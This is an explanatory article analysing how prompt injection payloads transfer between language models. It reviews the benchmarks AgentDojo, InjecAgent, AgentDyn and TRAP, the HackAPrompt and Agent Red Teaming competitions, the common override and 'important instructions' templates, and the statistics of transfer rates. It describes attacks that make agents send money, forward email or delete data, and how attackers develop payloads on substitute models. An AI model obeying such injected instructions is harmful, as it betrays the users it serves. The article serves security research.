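# Transfer of prompt injection payloads to language models the attacker never queried

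## What it means for an injection to transfer

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker places text, called the payload, where the model will process it, and the model carries out the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. For example, an assistant that sorts email may open a message asking it to forward the inbox to a stranger, and forward it.

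A payload that succeeds on one model may fail on another. This matters to attackers because they often cannot choose the model. Someone who hides a payload in a web page does not know which company's model will power the assistant that opens it, and may be unable to test the payload on that model beforehand. If payloads transferred reliably, an attacker could develop them on a free local model, and a company would gain little from monitoring who queries its own. The evidence on how well payloads transfer is mixed, partly because researchers use "transfer" to describe different measurements.

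The source model is the one on which the attacker found or tuned a payload, or first saw it succeed. The target model is the one on which somebody then tries the payload. An unseen model is a target that the attacker never queried while making the payload.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat model processes the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the results from tools such as a calendar or a web browser as a single sequence, with no separate channel in its architecture for each. Before each call, the surrounding software joins these messages using a chat template, a format particular to each model. The template inserts role tokens, which mark where each party's text begins and ends. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these tokens distinguish system instructions, user requests and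 tool outputs.

An agent, meaning a model that calls tools in a loop, goes through this at every step. In one of Hofer and colleagues' test cases, the user asks an agent running on Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's small open model, who else is coming to a networking event. The agent calls the calendar tool, the software appends the result to the sequence between tool-result markers, and the model continues predicting from there. Because the attacker has written text into a calendar entry, the agent sends an email that the user never requested. This happens without any software malfunction, since the model processes the planted sentence through the same attention mechanism as the user's question, and its developers trained it to follow instructions in its input.

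Developers intend role tokens to carry authority. System text should outrank user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. Training a model to apply this ranking is called instruction hierarchy training. But the ranking is learned, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found it shallower than one might hope. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open models, using identical web text inside different role tokens so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tokens themselves. They then wrapped the users' messages from 200 real conversations in the tokens for tool output. The classifiers still put the probability that this was user text at 76 to 88%, depending on the model, which indicates that the models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text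 even when the tokens marked it as tool output. All four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the classifiers measure these representations only indirectly, so the result does not settle how the largest closed models represent roles.

### Where the terms come from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an instruction to print something else instead. The model followed that instruction, even after he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes that input as code.

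Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison wanted GPT-3 to have similarly separate fields for instructions and data, but he soon learned that one GPT-3 variant already had them and that injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023 he considered this separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now agrees, writing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. David C of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that this is because the model only ever predicts the next token.

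Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model do a different task, from prompt leaking, where the attacker makes it reveal its instructions. They showed that simple handwritten inputs achieved both on GPT-3. In these early cases the attacker typed the payload into the application, which is direct injection. In indirect injection, the payload arrives through a document, web page, email or tool result, and the victim is an innocent user who, for example, asked for a summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro and to Greshake and colleagues (2023). Most work on transfer concerns indirect injection, since attackers who plant text for strangers to retrieve are less likely to know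 which model will process it.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, and Willison (2024) complained that people confuse the two. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his definitions. He defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, so an attack without such joining is not an injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat the model's own safety filters. The jailbreaker is usually a user who wants prohibited content. The two attacks overlap to a limited extent. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt.

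Results on jailbreaks do not carry over to injections without separate evidence. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse certain content, whereas an injected instruction may be ordinary in itself. Dziemian and colleagues built scenarios of this sort, including one in which an assistant triaging email marks a message about a contract deadline as read. Any user might legitimately ask for that, and the request is a problem only because of where it came from. An injection against an agent also has to produce a particular tool call with the correct arguments, which is harder than eliciting forbidden text, and a payload may fail on a second model simply because that model gets the call wrong.

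### Three attackers

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For transfer, the useful distinction is which models the attacker has queried.

An attacker with target access can send payloads to the model under attack, read the replies and revise. The 464 participants in Dziemian and colleagues' public competition had this access. A web interface showed them each agent's response, and they could try a payload many times before submitting it for judging. Success with such access shows that a model is vulnerable to someone who can practise on it, but it is not evidence of transfer.

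A substitute attacker queries only other models, then uses the payload against a target they have never queried. The transfer rate matters most for this attacker. The substitute is usually a model with open weights, because the attacker can run it without a provider watching and can compute gradients through it.

A blind attacker queries no models. They copy a known format or write a payload from general ideas about what models respond to. Without a source model, there is no transfer rate to compute, only the payload's success rate on each target. Blindness is a matter of degree. A format circulates publicly because it once worked on some model, so a blind attacker who copies it benefits from other people's queries, perhaps including queries to an earlier version of the target. The target's developers may also have seen the format and trained against it.

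Real data sets do not always distinguish these attackers. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their contestants could see a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it for another, which may inflate the apparent transfer between the two. A payload recorded under one model may therefore have been developed through attempts on several.

What the attacker knows about the situation is separate from which models they have queried. Hofer and colleagues distinguish single-task attackers, who know the user's exact request and the contents of the environment, from task-universal attackers, who must write a payload that works whatever the user asks. Dziemian and colleagues gave contestants the whole preceding conversation and the exact action to bring about, so they describe their results as an upper bound. A universal payload may work across tasks on one model and still fail on every other model.

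### A fixed string or a writer of strings

In the simplest experiment, the researcher copies the exact text that worked on the source model into the target's input. Hofer and colleagues did this with payloads from GCG, a search method that swaps tokens around the attacker's request until the source model becomes likely to comply. They optimized the payloads on Qwen3-4B and ran them unchanged on seven other models. A fixed string like this can depend on quirks of the source model, such as how its tokenizer splits an odd run of characters. Reusing a static template is a looser case, because the handwritten format stays fixed but the attacker can insert any goal.

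The alternative is to transfer an attacker model, a language model that somebody has prompted or trained to write injections. Its owner can develop it against substitute models, freeze it, and have it write a new payload for every case on the target. Only its general way of writing has to carry over, including its use of framings that models tend to act on. This can still work on the target when any particular payload that worked on the substitutes would fail.

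The skill of the payload's writer certainly matters. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, a method in which an attacker model proposes payloads and a second model scores the target's responses to guide the next round. Against Qwen3-4B, with the search for universal payloads otherwise unchanged, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker model raised the success rate from 10.7% to 45.2%. But the search uses the target's responses throughout, so it measures an attacker with access to the target. An attack counts as transfer to an unseen model only if the attacker model writes its payloads without seeing any response from the target. At most, it can send several payloads in the hope that one works. Not all studies that report an attacker model "generalizing" to new victims meet this condition, which matters more than the choice of architecture.

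### Success rates, transfer rates and base rates

Suppose a researcher runs the same N payloads on two models, A and B. Let a be the number that succeed on A, b the number that succeed on B, and c the number that succeed on both.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) of A | a / N |
| Base rate of B | b / N |
| Transfer rate from A to B | c / a |
| Transfer rate from B to A | c / b |
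| ASR@k | cases in which at least one of k payloads succeeds / all cases |

The base rate is just the target's ASR over every payload in the pool, whether or not it worked on the source.

Even attack success rate (ASR) depends on which attempts are counted and how success is defined. Dziemian and colleagues logged 271,588 attempts, of which contestants submitted 67,634 for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. They divide by all attempts, which gives an overall ASR of 3.2%; dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts triggered the harmful action, but the official ASR was 8.5% because in most scenarios the agent's final message also had to hide what had happened.

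ASR@k instead measures how often an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once. If every try had an independent 5% chance, ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tries on a single case are seldom independent, though, so ASR alone doesn't determine ASR@k. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' single-task and universal payloads had almost the same ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four attempts, however, the universal payloads succeeded at least once on 30% of cases, compared with about 14% for the single-task ones, which succeeded repeatedly on fewer cases.

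In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 payloads succeed on model A, 50 succeed on model B, and 30 succeed on both. The transfer rate from A to B is 30/100, or 30%, and the rate from B to A is 30/50, or 60%. The rates differ only because the same 30 payloads are divided by different totals. The difference alone does not show that payloads that succeed on B are stronger, even though fewer payloads succeed on B.

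But B's base rate is 5% and A's is 10%. A payload that worked on A is six times as likely to work on B as a payload picked at random (30% against 5%), and a payload that worked on B is six times as likely to work on A (60% against 10%). Relative to the base rates, the link is equally strong in both directions. If success on the two models were independent, about 5 payloads would succeed on both (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). The actual number is 30, six times as many.

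This is no accident of the numbers. Write P(A) for the share of payloads that succeed on A, and P(B|A) for the share of those that also succeed on B, which is the transfer rate from A to B. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels the shared term:

P(B|A) / P(A|B) = P(B) / P(A)

In the example, 30%/60% equals 5%/10%. When every payload in a set runs on both models, the two base rates fully determine the asymmetry between the two directions of transfer, so the asymmetry gives no further information about the payloads or the models' weaknesses.

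The identity also limits transfer towards robust models. Even if every payload that succeeds on B also succeeds on A, the rate from A to B cannot exceed P(B)/P(A). Here that limit is 50%, so the observed 30% is more than half of the maximum. The limit can be much lower. The most and least vulnerable models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had ASRs of 8.5% and 0.5%. If two models with those rates faced one common pool of payloads, transfer from the more vulnerable model to the more robust one could not exceed 6%. Low transfer towards more robust models is therefore to be expected, even without knowing how the attacks work.

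Dziemian and colleagues found such an asymmetry when they replayed winning payloads across models, and attributed it to the robustness of the source model. They suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but an asymmetry between two models is weak support for this explanation, since differing base rates would produce one anyway. The identity does not apply exactly to their replays, because they group payloads by the model on which a contestant won. A better test compares how often the payloads that beat A and the payloads that beat B succeed on a third model C. Both groups then face the same base rate, so a gap between them reflects the payloads. Even that gap might only mean that some payloads are better written than others, not that they exploit a deeper weakness.

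A transfer rate reported without a base rate can also make transfer look more impressive than it is, because some goals are easy for any attacker. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues inserted the malicious request as a plain command, with no optimization, and got about 25% success in the workplace-chat tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking agents. The same approach achieved almost nothing in the email and travel tasks. An elaborate payload that transfers at 25% on the chat tasks may therefore add nothing to the request it contains.

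### Why one run is not enough

The same payload can succeed on a model in one run and fail in another. Models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so two runs on identical input can diverge, and an agent that makes several tool calls can diverge at any of them. Perez and Ribeiro pointed out that GPT-3's randomness favours attackers, who can keep trying until something works.

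Randomness also distorts measurements of transfer. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 payloads that had each succeeded against some model, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked on. They report rerun success of 50% or more for the robust Claude and GPT families. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only in cases where the payload had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. On that model, the chosen single-task payloads averaged 61.3% success and the universal ones 47.5%.

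The reason is selection. If 50 of the 1,000 payloads in the invented pool succeed on A every time, and each of the other 950 succeeds once in nineteen runs, a single run yields about 100 successes, half of them lucky. If those 100 are run on A again, only about 53 succeed. A perfect copy of A, used as the target, would therefore show a transfer rate of 53%, so a 30% rate to another model should be compared with 53%, not 100%. If the researcher counted all 100 first-run successes as payloads that "work on A", much of the apparent loss between models would be run-to-run noise on A.

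The remedy is to run each payload several times on every model, including the source, and to measure the source's success rate on fresh runs rather than on the runs used to select the payload. Hofer and colleagues optimized each payload from four random starting points and evaluated each result six times, which accounts for chance in both the search and the target's sampling. However, their transfer test used 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal, and repeated runs don't make up for that limited variety. Very robust targets also require many more runs. If a payload's true success rate is 0.5%, a researcher needs about 600 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so twenty failures on such a model are very weak evidence that the payload can't transfer there.

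## Benchmarks that run the same handwritten payloads on many models

A benchmark of handwritten payloads keeps the attacker's text fixed and changes only the model. Researchers publish a set of tasks and a few static templates, then run them again when new models come out. The templates are older than those models, so their writers could not have queried the models when writing them. A run on a later model therefore approximates an attack by someone who copies a known format without querying the model.

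It is still only an approximation, since the writers tested their templates on the models available at the time, and developers may have trained later models to resist those templates.

### How a benchmark plants a payload and scores it

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank. Each holds data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, with placeholders for the attacker's text in some fields. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send money to another account. The payload is in a field that the agent has to read to do its job. The benchmark pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same application, which gave 629 cases from 97 user tasks and 27 goals in the first version. Later versions have more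 than 900.

When the agent finishes, a short program compares the bank's records before and after the run to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal by itself, as though the user had requested it. Hofer and colleagues explain that this gives a baseline for what the model can achieve under the best conditions, which helps distinguish a model that resists an instruction from one that cannot carry it out.

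*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) takes less work to run because it doesn't simulate an application. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, gives it a prewritten response containing the attacker's instruction, and checks its next action. In data-stealing attacks, GPT-4 generates the response of the tool that fetches the data, and the attack counts only if the agent then sends the data to the attacker. The headline success rate excludes malformed outputs. This is fair to weak models, but it scores each model on a slightly different set of cases, so the rates are poorly suited to computing transfer between two models.

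AgentDojo's tool results rarely contain an instruction that the agent should follow, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 60 tasks in which the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. It pairs these tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. The tasks take about seven steps on average, against three or four in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues also left personal details out of the attacker's instructions, on the grounds that real attackers usually aim at many strangers at once. Of the three benchmarks, *AgentDyn* comes closest to testing an attacker who knows neither the victim nor the model.

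All three make it easy to add models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo applications with identical scoring, to test whether security comparisons between models hold when the test conditions change.

### The common templates

Handwritten templates differ mainly in the reason they give the model for changing tasks. The plainest gives no reason and states only the attacker's command. An override template tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and the fixed phrase in InjecAgent is a more emphatic version of this. Others imitate a system message, or falsely state that the user's task is complete and a new one has begun. The template that most later studies use, which AgentDojo calls "important instructions", is written as a note from the user asking the agent to do something else before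 the original task. A variant for attackers who know the agent's tools also names the ones to call.

On GPT-4o, the important-instructions template worked clearly better than an override, the InjecAgent phrase or a plain command. Choosing the best of the four for each case raised the success rate by about another ten percentage points, so even in 2024 no single template was best for every case.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested how addressing the model and the user by name affects the template's success rate. On GPT-4o, the template succeeded in 45.8% of cases with generic wording, 47.7% with both names correct, and 23.7% when it addressed the model as Claude. For an attacker who doesn't know the target model, guessing both names correctly would therefore raise the success rate by about two points over generic wording, while guessing the wrong model would lower it by about 22.

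The same text can have opposite effects on two models. In InjecAgent, adding the fixed phrase to the attacker's instruction raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0% and lowered it on Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. Success also depends on how the developer builds the agent. Those GPT-4 figures come from an agent that learned to use tools from a long prompt. Against a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool calls, the attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases without the phrase and 7.1% with it.

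### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the important-instructions template succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time, often enough to be a practical threat. The rate varied widely by task. It was 92% in the Slack tasks, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, but one travel goal never succeeded because it required two unrelated actions and the agent often did only one. The introduction to Debenedetti and colleagues' paper puts success against the best-performing agents below 25%, a figure that cannot include GPT-4o. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

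Two studies from 2026 allow a comparison over time. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ran six AgentDojo templates as baselines for AutoInject, their automated attack. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also used a handwritten payload as a baseline, running the generic important-instructions template on models released up to September 2026.

| Model | Benchmark | Success of the important-instructions template | Source |
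|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 47.7% | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 22.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1-nano | AgentDojo | 20.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5-nano | AgentDojo | 1.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | AgentDojo | 0.0% | Yin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | AgentDojo | 0.0% | Yin and colleagues |
| GPT-6-Luna | AgentDyn | 0.0% | Yin and colleagues |
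| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AgentDojo | 8.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 23.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | AgentDyn | 0.0% | Yin and colleagues |

Yin and colleagues also report 0.0% on AgentDyn for Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 and 1.3, GLM-5.3-flash and DeepSeek-v4-flash.

The models differ in size as well as age, and the last rows use a harder benchmark, so the table does not isolate the effect of age. But the fall is too large and consistent for either difference to explain it. Among OpenAI's models, it appears even in the AgentDojo results alone, and the sharpest drop, from 20.2% to 1.2%, is between two models of the same "nano" class.

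A newer model can be easier to attack, since the template worked about three times as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash as on its predecessor. The link between capability and vulnerability has also changed since 2024. GPT-5-nano completed 80% of the ordinary user tasks and GPT-4.1-nano completed 39%, yet GPT-5-nano was much harder to hijack.

The important-instructions template no longer helped on GPT-5-nano. It succeeded in about 11 of the 949 cases, while the plain command succeeded in about 15, or 1.6%. The few remaining successes were cases in which the agent would follow the injected text without any framing. Chen and colleagues' success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which peaked at 5.7% with the template that names the tools, are harder to interpret. They cover only the banking tasks, and the provider used to access the model adds its own injection filter, so the rates reflect both the model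 and the filter.

### Which payloads succeed on both of two models

Separate success rates for each model do not show whether the same payloads work on several models. To find that out, researchers have to compare results payload by payload, as Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) did for browser agents in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*.

They used working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and wrote 18 ordinary tasks. They placed a message with a button or link in text that outsiders can edit on such sites, such as a review or an event's location. Each message combines one of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, such as authority or social proof, with one of five known ways of manipulating language models. The 35 combinations and 18 tasks make 630 cases, and an attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button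 or link. They tested every model on all 630 cases and did not tune the messages to any particular model, so the base-rate identity from the previous section holds exactly.

Success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. The override messages were again the weakest of the five types, with 110 successes in 756 runs across the six models, compared with 232 for messages ending in a string of odd tokens.

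Korgul and colleagues then computed transfer between every pair of models. Payloads that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for payloads that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that payloads transfer better when the source model is more robust, and that an attacker can develop payloads on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

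Most of this asymmetry comes from dividing the same number of shared cases by different totals. GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273. The transfer rate is 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26.0% in the other direction, and both rates correspond to 71 cases. The counts match in this way for all fifteen pairs in the matrix, which makes it possible to recover the success counts that the paper does not report.

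Only 80 payloads worked on GPT-5, so at most 80 of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1 (29.3%) could have transferred to GPT-5. The observed rate of 26.0% is close to that limit. The table gives the limit for each source model, averaged over its five targets.

| Source model | Successes out of 630 | Mean transfer to the other five | Highest mean the counts allow | Share of that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
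| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 95.4% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 88.8% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 76.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 49.5% | 79% |

Mean transfer falls steadily as the number of successes on the source model rises, and so does the maximum possible transfer. As a share of that maximum, mean transfer is between 72% and 83% for all six source models, with GPT-5 highest and DeepSeek-R1 second.

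The few payloads that beat GPT-5 were still strong ones that worked on nearly every model. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, a third model, they succeeded 90.0% of the time, while the payloads that beat DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 39.2% of the time. The base rate for both groups was 20.3%, the success rate of a random payload from the pool.

Payloads that work on a source model can transfer well even if that model is not robust. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate probably reflects incompetence as much as resistance. Yet the payloads that worked on it transferred as well as those that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, another model on which few payloads worked. Having the same developer mattered less than one might expect, at least in the one pair that allows a check. Of the 80 payloads that worked on GPT-5, 72 also worked on Claude but only 65 worked on GPT-OSS-120B,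 which is also from OpenAI and was the easier target overall.

A payload's success depended partly on whether it used a button or a link. Korgul and colleagues alternated the two between sets of tasks, and 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 came from buttons. In a controlled comparison on a single email task, the same messages succeeded 46 to 66% of the time with a button and 6 to 9% with a link, on three models. Much of the transfer in this benchmark may therefore reflect a shared tendency of browser agents to click buttons more readily than links. That tendency would help an attacker just as much, but it makes the benchmark weaker evidence about whether a persuasive sentence found on one model will work on another.

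An attacker can use the matrix to estimate a payload's chance of success on GPT-5 without querying that model. A payload picked at random from the pool succeeds there 12.7% of the time. One that already worked on DeepSeek-R1 succeeds 26.0% of the time, and one that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeds 56.2% of the time. Finding a payload that works on Claude takes more trials, since about one in five does, compared with more than two in five on DeepSeek-R1.

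Small changes that fit the payload to the user's likely task also often helped across models. Korgul and colleagues tested this on two tasks, changing at most a fifth of the message, for example by mentioning the details of an event instead of unspecified content. Successes on the calendar task rose from 7 to 39 out of 210, and all six models showed an increase. On the food-delivery task the total rose from 14 to 35, but GPT-5 stayed at zero and DeepSeek-R1 dropped slightly. Korgul and colleagues caution that the sample is small.

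The main weakness of the matrix is that the full set was run only once. Three runs on a sample of 120 cases gave overall success rates within three points of one another, but the same cases may not have succeeded each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed one calendar payload in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another. Some of the missing 17 to 28% in the table's last column may be noise of this kind.

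### Models used as judges

The same check gives a less encouraging result for an earlier study of language models that grade text. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tried to change the judge's score by planting instructions in the text being graded and, in some tests, in the judge's own template. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or flipped the verdict between two answers. The judges were three small or mid-sized open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The paper calls the closed models frontier models, but newer ones have long since replaced both.

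Three of the four attacks Maloyan and Namiot tested were handwritten: a plain command, a string of rare words followed by a command, and a command wrapped in relevant-sounding context. A genetic search produced the fourth. Transfer rates ranged from 50.5% to 62.6% between open models, and from 22.4% to 35.2% from open to frontier models. Maloyan and Namiot infer that attacks that transfer between open models exploit shared weaknesses, and that frontier models process such inputs in a fundamentally different way.

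| Attack | Open-to-open transfer | Success on open models overall | Open-to-frontier transfer | Success on frontier models overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 62.6% | 61.4% | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| Rare words, then command | 50.5% | 50.6% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| Command in relevant context | 61.0% | 61.0% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Genetic search | 58.3% | 68.1% | 35.2% | 44.3% |

The transfer rates add little information to the overall success rates. The handwritten attacks transferred between open models at almost exactly the rate at which they succeeded on those models overall, and all four attacks did slightly worse on frontier models after working on an open one than they did overall. Taken at face value, success on one judge gave no information about success on another, which would be surprising because some essays and phrasings should be easier to exploit on any model. More likely, the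 transfer tests used a different pool of cases from the overall rates, or counted payloads that had not first succeeded on the source model. Maloyan and Namiot define the transfer rate as successful transfers divided by transfer attempts, which does not rule out either explanation.

The reported margins of error also call for caution. They are about ±4 points for rates based on 200 trials, where simple sampling error alone would give about ±7. The study supports the simpler finding that these handwritten attacks worked about half as often on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as on the open models, but it is weak evidence about transfer.

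### What a score of zero can mean

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 against treating their benchmark as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against the next. The 0.0% scores of 2026 illustrate the problem. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker model on other targets, then ran it on five models on which they report that a static template scored 0.0%: GPT-6-Luna, Muse-Spark-1.2, GLM-5.3-flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-flash. The attacker model succeeded in 6.6% of single attempts on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash.

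A static test can also rank models in the wrong order. The template still worked on only one of the six models, with a 3.6% success rate, and that model was a version of Qwen3.6-27B that its developers had specially trained to resist injection. This made it the most vulnerable of the six by the static test, but it was clearly safer than DeepSeek-v4-flash against the trained attacker, which succeeded on it in 49.0% of single attempts.

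An attack may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's resistance to injection. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, while AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once. They suggest that asking first may well be a good defence, but a test that ends at the question doesn't measure what the agent would do after a hurried user replied.

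A success rate of zero is also weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. The 560 cases in AgentDyn all use one template, with 28 different goals inserted and tried against 60 tasks. They are good evidence that someone who copies that template will almost never succeed against these models, but almost no evidence about how often a differently worded payload would succeed.

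## Public competitions whose winning payloads were replayed on other models

Public competitions produce more varied wording than a static template because hundreds or thousands of people write payloads and revise the ones that fail. After three contests between 2023 and 2026, the organizers replayed winning payloads on models other than the ones those payloads had originally beaten. Contestants could query every model in the contest, so only the replays are evidence about transfer.

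### HackAPrompt

More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for the HackAPrompt competition in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, each of which gave contestants a prompt with a gap for their own text. Most were modelled on a small application, such as a translator or a story writer. Contestants had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key, so every injection was direct. They could attack three models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model that the organizers ran themselves. Prompts succeeded 7 to 8% of the time on each model.

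The organizers sampled prompts that had beaten each of these models, spread across the challenges, and ran them all on the contest's three models and on Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4, which were not in the contest. Some prompts also worked on other models, but not consistently. On FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-4, prompts that had beaten GPT-3 worked better than those that had beaten ChatGPT.

Each comparison uses a single target model, so the difference comes from the prompts. The result also fits poorly with the idea that payloads from robust models transfer best. ChatGPT had been the harder model to attack in the organizers' tests before the contest, yet the prompts that beat it transferred less well. Schulhoff and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 resembles FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 because all three are completion models, which continue a text, and that OpenAI may have hardened GPT-4 against attacks already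 known from ChatGPT.

The contest's scoring may have contributed too, because it doubled the points for beating ChatGPT. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the target phrase, which spoiled the answer, so some contestants padded their input with thousands of tokens until the length limit left room for only a five-token reply. A payload fitted to one model's length limit is unlikely to work on a model with a different limit.

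Winning prompts also sometimes failed when replayed on the models they had originally beaten. Those that had beaten ChatGPT did poorly on it because OpenAI had released a new version since the contest, which made it in effect a new target. FLAN-T5 had not changed, but almost 10% of the prompts that had beaten it failed in the replay. All of those failures came from a challenge whose hidden key changed at random from run to run. Across the contest, the organizers found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

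### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in the Agent Red Teaming challenge. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes in 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a policy for the agent to obey.

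In direct attacks, the attacker was the user, who might ask a medical clerk agent for another patient's records. In indirect attacks, the attacker planted text in a tool's output, such as an event description intended to make the agent delete the user's calendar. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The transfer analysis pools the two kinds, so it covers users breaking a developer's rules as well as outsiders hijacking an agent.

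To build a benchmark, Zou and colleagues filtered the winners with a stricter automatic judge, then sampled up to five for each pairing of the 22 models and 44 scenarios. This gave them 4,700 payloads out of a possible 4,840. They ran these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One payload per scenario broke the agent's policy in 20 to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten payloads per scenario raised this to nearly 100% for most models. Zou and colleagues report that the payloads generalized well to the two unseen models.

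A success rate near 100% with 100 tries shows only that some known payload works in almost every scenario, which can be true even when most payloads fail. Each scenario has about 107 payloads in the benchmark, so an attacker with 100 tries uses nearly all of them. If each try had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The model o4-mini judged the replays, including those run against o4-mini itself.

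Zou and colleagues also tabulated success by source and target model. Payloads found on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, which the researchers take to mean that a payload's transfer rate can measure its strength. o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were the easiest targets. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same payloads.

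Base rates explain why some targets are easy, but not why one source's payloads succeed more often than another's on the same target. The benchmark is well suited to comparing sources because almost every model contributed its full five payloads in almost every scenario. The success of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's payloads therefore cannot be due to an easier set of scenarios.

The organizers added o3 late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. It may also have inflated transfer from o3, because contestants by then had payloads that worked on other models. Any of these that also succeeded against o3 would be expected to work on the other models again.

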